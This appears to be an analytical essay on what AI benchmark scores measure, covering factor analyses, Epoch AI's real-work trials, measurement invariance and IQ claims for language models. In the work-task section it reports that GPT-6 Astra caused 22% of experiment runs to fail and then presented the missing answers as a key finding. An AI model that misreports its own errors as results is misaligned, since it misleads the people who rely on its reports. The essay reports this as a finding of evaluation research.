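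Kearns fitted this model to the scores of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 sets of multiple-choice problems from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. The problems include tracking shuffled objects and detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of the language models' size, so size explains only some of the agreement between the sets.

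Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the sets shared and tended to rise with model size. Kearns's model instead found three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mainly a stand-in for size rather than a general ability. The results support this only weakly. A version that used the adjusted scores but left out size produced almost the same three factors, so the dominant factor seems to have split because of the adjustment rather than the information about size. One of the new factors is also more closely related to size than the dominant factor was.

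A harder test of ability estimates is whether they predict scores that were not used to make them. Kearns left out one set of problems at a time, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18 sets, and used those estimates to predict the top fifth of scores on the omitted set.

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Kearns's model | 1.156 |
| A rival method that makes no allowance for test-specific error | 1.473 |
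| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The first two methods both did far better than size alone, so a model's results on other problems contain useful information that its size doesn't. This is some evidence for abilities that carry over from one set of problems to another. The advantage of Kearns's model over the rival method is much less certain, because it is not statistically significant (p = 0.637) and about 70% of it comes from a single set of problems.

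The sample is also less informative than its size suggests. An earlier study of the same leaderboard cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones, while Kearns dropped only models with missing results. All the problems are also multiple-choice, so the tests could agree because they share a shortcut. If the answer options in every set contained a clue, models that were good at finding clues would do well on all the sets, and researchers could mistake this for an ability. Agreement between tests in very different formats, such as matrix puzzles, grid puzzles and games, would be more convincing.

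### Predicting performance at work

Real work differs even more from a puzzle, which makes it a demanding check on what a score means. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, and its staff have also turned some of their own work into tasks for AI systems. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

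*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports scores from an earlier round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Each score is the percentage of items on a marking scheme that the model's work satisfied, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. A score of 65% is still a failure, because a person would have to find and fix the mistakes. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

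That round had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt per task and roughly the information a new employee would get. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the index at the time, 169 to 166, but did no better on the work tasks.

Eleven tasks are too few to measure the difference between two models precisely. Suppose the gap between them varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 11 tasks, the margin of error on the average gap would be about 17 points either way, so even a 15-point lead could be due to chance. With 100 tasks, the margin would be about 5 points. With only one attempt per task, it is also unclear how much a model's results vary between runs.

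A small set of tasks is better at showing that a problem exists, because that doesn't require a precise average. One badly designed experiment is enough to prove that a leading model can mistake its own error for a discovery, and repeated failures across 11 varied tasks are good evidence that it can't yet do such work unsupervised.

A ranking also depends on which tasks researchers choose, so adding more tasks would not solve every problem. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable 5.2, but found Astra weak at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, so their average measures something different from Epoch AI's.

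An overall score can hide such differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, which differ slightly from October's figures. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. A buyer who needed a programmer and went by the overall score would have wrongly chosen Astra.

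The index may still predict performance at work. The leading models have nearly the same index score, so it can hardly separate them, but it may do better over a wider range of scores. Mantell and Stewart report that models with downloadable weights, which generally trail the leaders on benchmarks, struggled even with the well-defined tasks. Testing properly whether the index predicts performance would require many models of varied ability and enough tasks to measure each one well.

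Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores can overstate a model's usefulness. Designers often choose tasks because they are easy to grade, which weakens the test's content. Developers sometimes train models for the benchmark, which can change the response process. Many benchmarks also compare new models with older ones rather than with a competent person, so a rising score may show progress but not how much more is needed.

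### Ranking without a theory

Someone who only wants to choose a model may not care what a score measures. If models with higher scores reliably do better at the buyer's work, the score is useful whether it reflects fluid intelligence, size or something nobody has named. On this view, a reasoning test can be useful without a theory of reasoning, just as an exam that predicts job performance is useful even if nobody can say exactly which ability it measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index tracks progress over time without a theory of intelligence. The jump in ARC-AGI-1 scores in 2024 also correctly signalled that reasoning models were a major advance, even though researchers still disagree about what the test measures.

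The reply is good as long as new cases resemble those in which someone checked the prediction, but it offers no way to tell when a score will stop predicting usefulness. Among general-purpose models, a high ARC-AGI-1 score was a reasonable sign of broad ability. Then the Tiny Recursive Model, which can't write a sentence, matched o4-mini's score. Asking how each system got its answers would have given people reason to expect this, but the ranking alone did not. Developers who aim for a particular test can likewise make its score a poor predictor of usefulness.

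A ranking also shows only which system is better, but some decisions depend on whether a system has an ability at all. Kearns points to the European Union's AI Act, which puts a general-purpose model in a stricter category if it has "high impact capabilities", judged partly by benchmarks. A regulator therefore needs to know what a score shows about the model's abilities, not just how the model ranks. So does a company that treats a low score as evidence that a model can't do something dangerous. If the harness or a misread image caused the low score, the model might succeed outside the test.

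A model may score higher than the average person on matrix puzzles, but this shows that it reasons better only if the puzzles measure the same ability in both. Evidence that a score predicts school grades in people doesn't show that it predicts anything similar in a language model.

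## Whether tests made for people measure the same thing in machines

Psychologists can use a matrix test, which takes less than an hour, to help predict how a person will do at school or at work, because people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The same puzzles can be as informative about a machine only if machines' scores correlate in a similar way.

### The general factor in people

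Spearman proposed the general factor, *g*, in 1904 to explain these correlations. The simplest version of his theory is:

score on a test = loading × *g* + a part specific to that test

Scores and *g* are both expressed in standard deviations from the average, and a test's loading measures how closely its scores follow *g*. If *g* is all that two tests have in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. For example, if a matrix test and a vocabulary test both have a loading of 0.7, their correlation is 0.49. We would then expect someone who scores two standard deviations above average on the matrix test to be about one above average in vocabulary.

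Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, summarises the evidence for *g*. A single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of tests. Factors calculated from quite different sets of tests correlate above 0.95. *g* also predicts education, job performance and health, and there is even some evidence of a general factor in mice.

This does not prove that *g* is a single ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson suggested that each test draws on many small, independent processes, and that tests correlate because they share some of them. Suppose there are 100 such processes, all equally important, and each test uses 60 of them at random. Two tests will then share about 36, which gives a correlation of about 36 ÷ 60 = 0.6. One factor would summarise the scores well even though no single ability caused them. Another theory is that abilities help each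 other develop during childhood.

Scores on matrix puzzles predict vocabulary scores whichever theory is right, because the prediction relies only on the correlation between the two. But researchers measured that correlation in people. The prediction fails for the Tiny Recursive Model, which solves grid puzzles but has no vocabulary.

### When equal scores mean different abilities

Psychologists often have to compare groups of people who differ in language or culture, and they check such comparisons for measurement invariance. A test is invariant if the same score means the same level of ability in both groups. The usual model is:

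score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The intercept is the expected score when ability is zero, where zero is just a reference point on the scale. The loading is the number of points each extra unit of ability adds to the expected score.

Suppose the loading is 10 for everyone, but the intercept is 50 for people and 70 for machines. Leaving error aside, a person who scores 80 has an ability of (80 − 50) ÷ 10 = 3, while a machine with the same score has an ability of (80 − 70) ÷ 10 = 1. The machine's extra 20 points could come from a clue in the answer options that people rarely use, or from practice on similar puzzles. A harness that discards a model's reasoning would lower the machine's intercept.

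In this example, ten extra points still mean one extra unit of ability in both groups, so gaps between test-takers are comparable even though levels are not. Psychologists call this weaker condition metric invariance. It would fail too if the loading for machines were 5, because a ten-point lead would then mean two units of ability among machines and one among people.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a stricter definition from the psychometrician William Meredith. Among test-takers of equal ability, the whole distribution of scores must be the same in every group:

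F(score | ability, group) = F(score | ability)

They add that invariance can also fail between two AI models. The knowledge test MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training on law can raise a model's total score a good deal without making it more intelligent.

Nobody can observe ability directly, so a 20-point lead on one test could come from two extra units of ability or from a higher intercept. Researchers need several items to distinguish these explanations. Greater ability should raise scores on all the items, in proportion to their loadings. If machines are well ahead on some items and well behind on others, a difference in a single ability can't explain the results.

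### Comparing people and models item by item

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found such a pattern when they gave 54 openly available models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data.

| Task | People correct | Models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat nine digits in order | 33% | 75% |
| Repeat three digits in reverse | 96% | 61% |
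| Name a colour when the word shown matches it | 98% | 93% |
| Name a colour when the word shown names another colour | 93% | 56% |

The models were far better than people with nine digits in order and far worse with three in reverse, so a total score for the digit tasks would mean different things in the two groups. Part of the reason is that the digits stayed in the model's text while it answered, whereas people had to remember them. Hou and colleagues did not give the text versions to people, so some of the differences may come from the changed format. The gap on mismatched colour words was much smaller in the nine largest models. The study included no closed models, so it doesn't show how the strongest systems would compare.

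The tasks also correlated differently in people and models. Digit span and a second memory task, in which the test-taker spots letters that repeat after two or three steps, correlated at 0.32 in people and 0.08 in models. Digit span and the colour task correlated at 0.06 in people and 0.44 in models. But the overall strength of clustering among related tasks mostly showed no statistically reliable difference between people and models.

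*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) found more agreement between people and models in a detective game, where both solved cases from written evidence that arrived in stages. During nine months of 2025, the models rose from the bottom quarter of the human group to about the top 5%. The features of a case mostly affected people and models alike, but models did worse on longer cases, and reasoning models had an advantage early on, when there was little evidence. The overall similarity is roughly what we would expect if the game measured a similar ability in both, although similar difficulty doesn't prove invariance.

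Sühr and colleagues compared loadings directly, but for a personality test. People's agreement that they were inventive had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained 36% (0.60²) of the variation in their answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%. The researchers treated 100 runs of GPT-4 as 100 test-takers, a choice they admit is disputable. A comparable study of reasoning puzzles would need many people and many different models to answer each item in the same format.

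### The argument against IQ scores for AI

IQ tests set the average human score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on unpublished puzzles from the testing site Tracking AI, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). It was the first model to pass 130 on that set, followed by Claude Fable 5 at 130. In *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 called GPT-5.6 smarter than 99% of people and added that models had already passed 140 on Tracking AI's public test. Jaš (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, plots similar scores over time and projects future ones.

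The arithmetic behind the 99% is right. A score of 136 is 2.4 standard deviations above average, higher than about 99.2% of people would get. The argument against calling it the model's IQ goes as follows:

1. An IQ score ranks a test-taker against norms that come from people.
2. Machines differ from people in memory, speed and training, so the puzzles may not measure the same ability in them.
3. The abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in the same way in machines.
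4. Therefore, an IQ score does not tell us about a machine's other abilities what it tells us about a person's.

A defender can accept the first premise and deny that it matters. We can time a horse and rank it among human runners, although no horse helped to set the norms, because a stopwatch measures speed in both species. Sühr and colleagues instead compare testing a machine to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Researchers use invariance studies to test whether a matrix test measures the same thing in people and machines. Even a simple ranking requires a representative sample of people who took the same unpublished puzzles.

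The best reply to the second premise is that people also differ in memory, speed and training, and psychologists still test them. Researchers can control for some of these differences, for instance by using unpublished puzzles or removing time limits. Vahdati and colleagues describe ARC as "culture-fair" because it assumes only core knowledge and so lets people and machines compete on equal terms. The reply is weaker for memory. Matrix puzzles with many rules are hard partly because people have to keep several rules in mind at once. For a model that can write down each rule and read it back, five rules may be little harder than two. Researchers could easily check this by comparing which puzzles people and models get wrong.

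The third premise is an empirical claim, and one example supports it. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the versions that scored 136. Yet with the settings OpenAI recommends, it did worse on the public ARC-AGI-3 games than the average human tester. We would expect a person with an IQ of 136 to do better than that average. NVIDIA's harness raised the model's ARC-AGI-3 score well above the human average, but its IQ score still did not predict well how it would do under ordinary conditions. The usual reply is that one model proves little, and that across many models, benchmark scores correlate with one another even more strongly than people's test scores do.

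### A general factor across AI models

Several studies support that reply. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) analysed two leaderboards, one of 1,232 models and one of 88, and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation in performance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Hou and colleagues, however, found only 39% on their psychological tasks. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and, according to Kearns, found three factors rather than one, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension.

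These percentages are high partly because the models differ so much. If psychologists tested toddlers, ten-year-olds and adults together, almost all mental abilities would correlate strongly, and even shoe size would correlate with vocabulary. Early and late language models differ at least as much. Krakauer allowed for this by removing the average improvement over time from each benchmark. This lowered the factor's share from 90% to 77%, so release date explains only some of the pattern.

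Model size also explains some of the main factor, which correlated with size at 0.48 in Ilić's data and 0.80 in Hou and colleagues'. Kearns adds that the models in such studies are not a random sample, since companies may release only those that do well in internal tests, and that available models change so fast that a factor found one year may not appear the next.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two situations that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" situation, a single ability underlies performance on everything, so improving it raises every score. In the "contingent" situation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want all of them. The analysis also found a weak second dimension, on which Claude models did especially well at using software tools but less well at vision and advanced mathematics.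 This is slight evidence for the contingent view, since a single ability would not produce such a trade-off. Epoch AI has also found that benchmarks in different categories correlate almost as strongly (median 0.68) as those in the same category (median 0.79), which fits both situations.

A factor across models helps predict a new model's scores on some benchmarks from its scores on others, if the new model resembles the ones analysed. But a factor describes differences between models, so it doesn't show that any one of them has a single reasoning ability.

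Finding a general factor in AI models doesn't put them on the human scale. Krakauer converts the factor into scores from 0 to 100, where Llama 2 70B Chat gets 0 and o1-preview gets 100. The 100 means only that o1-preview scored highest of the 19 models. Similarly, finding a general factor in mice doesn't let researchers assign a mouse a human IQ. Even if people and models each have a general factor, researchers would still have to show that the two are the same.

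### Alternatives to a single IQ

Some researchers keep human tests but add controls. Hou and colleagues, for example, check whether a difference remains among models that pass an easier part of the task, and they compare types of error as well as totals. In the repeated-letter task, both people and models are more easily fooled by near misses than by ordinary letters. But models also wrongly accept 33% of ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people, a difference that would not appear in a study of near misses alone. This approach makes good use of human data, but the human categories may not suit machines. Kearns describes a later study in which Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to group benchmarks by abilities that psychologists recognise in people, such as fluid reasoning, and could not get an acceptable fit.

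José Hernández-Orallo and Chollet would instead start from a formal definition of intelligence. In the late 1990s, Hernández-Orallo proposed puzzles whose difficulty depends on the length and running time of the shortest program that generates the pattern. This defines difficulty independently of who takes the test. But nobody can calculate it exactly for realistic problems, and the same is true of Chollet's measure of learning efficiency, which comes from the same branch of mathematics. Designers still have to use their judgement, and ARC still depends on human psychology because it relies on core knowledge.

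Others would give up the single scale. Krakauer suggests describing how many dimensions a system's abilities have and which ones it covers. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to find traits on which AI models really differ, even if those traits mean nothing for people, and to treat existing benchmarks as rankings. Reporting a separate score for each ability keeps information that an average loses. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that OpenAI's o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on a 2025 mathematics competition, yet it was consistently in the bottom half of 24 models on their tests of formal proof. Language models from 2024 also tended to beat the average adult on graduate-level science questions but score far lower than the average adult on ARC-AGI-1, so no single ranking of models and adults could have matched both results.

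But a profile's value depends on its categories. Hou and colleagues grouped their tasks under labels for human abilities, such as "working memory", and tested whether the groups helped to predict a model's scores. About 15% of all possible groupings of the same sizes did at least as well, so the labels had no reliable advantage.

Profiles seem the best choice for comparing people with machines, provided researchers test each ability separately for invariance. Formal definitions could supply the difficulty scale for each ability in a profile. An IQ-style total may still be convenient for tracking progress among similar models, as long as nobody reads it as a percentile of human intelligence.

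### Whether machines should solve puzzles as people do

Millière and Rathkopf consider it a bias to demand humanlike solutions from a machine, and measurement invariance doesn't require them. Meredith's condition concerns only abilities and scores, so a machine that tests thousands of small programs could satisfy it alongside a person who simply sees the pattern. One can therefore consistently reject IQ scores for machines without making the human method the standard. In practice, though, different methods tend to make different puzzles hard, so an unfamiliar method is a reason to check for invariance, even though it isn't a fault in itself.

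Beger and colleagues' reply is about the people who have to work with these systems. A user might check a program on ten cases, find all ten answers right, and trust it with an eleventh that looks similar to a human. If the program groups cases differently, it may fail on the eleventh without any warning the user could recognise. Shared concepts also make a system easier to correct, because an instruction such as "ignore the shape underneath" works only if the system can tell which shape is underneath.

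People can learn to predict a system that doesn't share their concepts, as pilots do with an autopilot, but this takes training and a system that doesn't change every few months. An unfamiliar method causes the user little trouble when a computer can check every answer, as with a formal proof, but shared concepts are worth testing for when people have to judge in advance which cases a system will get right. To test for them, researchers could show volunteers a model's answers to some puzzles, ask them to predict its answers to others, and compare their success with how well they predict another person's answers.
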